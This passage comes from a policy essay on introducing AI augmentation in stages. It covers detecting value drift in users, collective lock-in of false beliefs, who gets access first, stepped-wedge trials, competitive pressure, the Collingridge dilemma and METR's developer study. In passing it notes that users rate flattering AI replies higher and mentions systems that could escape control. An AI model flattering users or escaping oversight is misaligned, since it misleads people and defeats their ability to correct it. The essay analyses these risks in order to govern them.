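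Value drift is much harder to detect, because participants judge the change with values that it may have altered. Their satisfaction is weak evidence, since people give higher ratings to flattering replies. Someone outside the programme has to compare their current views with what they wrote at the start. Outsiders can notice changes that the person doesn't, as carers of patients with brain stimulation may have done, but they can also mistake growth for damage. A man who becomes a vegetarian after talking to an AI assistant may be right to do so even if it worries his brother. The judges should probably include people with different values and people who don't use the tool, and they should ask whether the change depended on anything false.

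Some harms appear only when many people use the same system. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a group of $N$ people becomes locked in to a false belief when $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is greater than 1. If the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 0.01, the result is about 0.04 for a trial of 392 people, well below the threshold, but about 10 for 100,000 users. The weights might shrink as the group grew, but the small trial couldn't show whether they would. Similarly, a trial with a few hundred enhanced workers won't show what happens to wages, elections or public consultations when everybody has the tool. Each stage has to look for new dangers as well as repeat the old tests with more people.

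Staging could concentrate power further, because somebody has to choose who goes first. Suppose each stage lasts ten months and the same group always starts on a new version when the public gets the previous one. If capability doubles every four months, that group would remain about 5.7 times as capable as everyone else throughout the programme. Regulators could avoid this by drawing a new group for each version. Members of the old group would keep the version they had, which would also let researchers follow its effects for longer.

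### Whether to restrict access at all

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen argues for making strong enhancement generally available. He thinks restricting it to good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Excluding others would also cause conflict, and he thinks they would be right to object. Parents already use embryo screening to reduce their children's risk of disease, which gives society a strong interest in equal access once the expensive early development is over. He also thinks that if one country enhanced its people without sharing the method, others might hurry to build AGI to avoid falling behind.

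He does not claim that an inventor has to share a new method immediately. He assumes general access partly because it makes his own case harder to argue, since he can't answer every worry by saying that only decent people would be enhanced.

The case for restriction is strongest where one user can do irreversible harm. If one person releases a virus, a well-meaning majority can't undo it. This is why AI companies keep their strongest cybersecurity tools for approved customers and why some philosophers want moral enhancement to come first. For ordinary tools, the better argument is that starting with a small group limits the damage from an unexpected fault. Researchers also need people who don't use the tools as a comparison group to measure their effects.

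Much of this disagreement disappears if the restriction is short and random. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* mentions the stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the treatment but the groups start at different times, usually in random order. The groups still waiting serve as the comparison. A city could introduce an AI tutor to a fifth of its schools every six months, chosen by lottery so that no headteacher could get it early through connections. But after two years every school would have the tutor, and researchers would have no comparison group for harms that take longer to appear. Dangerous abilities also need a separate rule, because a tool that can design pathogens should not be handed out by lottery.

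### Competition and the difficulty of going back

A company that held a model back for a ten-month trial while its rival didn't would fall behind by the same factor of 5.7. Its customers might not wait, since they could probably download an equally good open-weight model before the trial ended. And if the company updated its assistant every two months, the trial's results would apply to a version the company had already replaced five times. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version during a study, which makes the result clearer but doesn't stop the product from changing.

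Drug companies put up with long trials partly because their competitors can't legally sell untested drugs either. A government could similarly require every assistant sold in its country to pass the same test. Testing would then no longer put a company at a disadvantage against domestic competitors, but it still would against companies and armies abroad, so Aguirre's stricter limits depend on agreement between at least the United States and China. Laws also take time to pass and apply. He notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect, long enough for capability to double ten times on the same assumption.

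In 1980, the social scientist David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Introducing augmentation in stages can solve this problem only if people discover the harm before they rely on the tool, which they may not.

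METR (2026) had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. In an experiment that began in August 2025, 57 developers worked on their own projects and agreed to do a random selection of their tasks without AI. Many others refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of his AI-free tasks. METR concluded that its results were unreliable and decided to redesign the study.

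The developers could probably still have done the work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also put some people off. But if programmers with a median of ten years' experience won't give up AI for a few tasks, a regulator will have trouble taking it away from a whole profession. Regular periods without the tool would help, because people would stay used to working without AI and the regulator would find out early whether it could still withdraw the tool.

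Aguirre thinks the decision should come even earlier, before anyone builds the system. Once companies have deployed a system and others have matched it, he writes, it is "exceedingly difficult to roll back". An unreleased system is also dangerous because its makers will want to recover their costs and others may steal it. These are good reasons to decide that early about systems that could escape control. But deciding that early doesn't work for slow effects on users, because nobody can measure how a tool changes people until some of them have used it.

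AI assistants came into mass use without controlled stages. According to a survey cited by the Education Endowment Foundation, 66.5 per cent of 13- to 18-year-olds use AI to support their literacy and learning, so most of this age group will have started using it before the foundation's trials begin. The trials can still compare guided AI with ordinary AI, or heavier use with lighter use, but teenagers who have never used AI are becoming harder to find.

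Regulators can still require future forms of augmentation to be introduced in stages. These might include assistants that act for hours without asking for approval, tutors for young children, or a memory feature that lets one company's product remember a person's information for life. Implants for healthy people would be the easiest to introduce this way. Each implant requires surgery, so the number of users would grow slowly, and researchers could compare them with the billions of people who don't have one.
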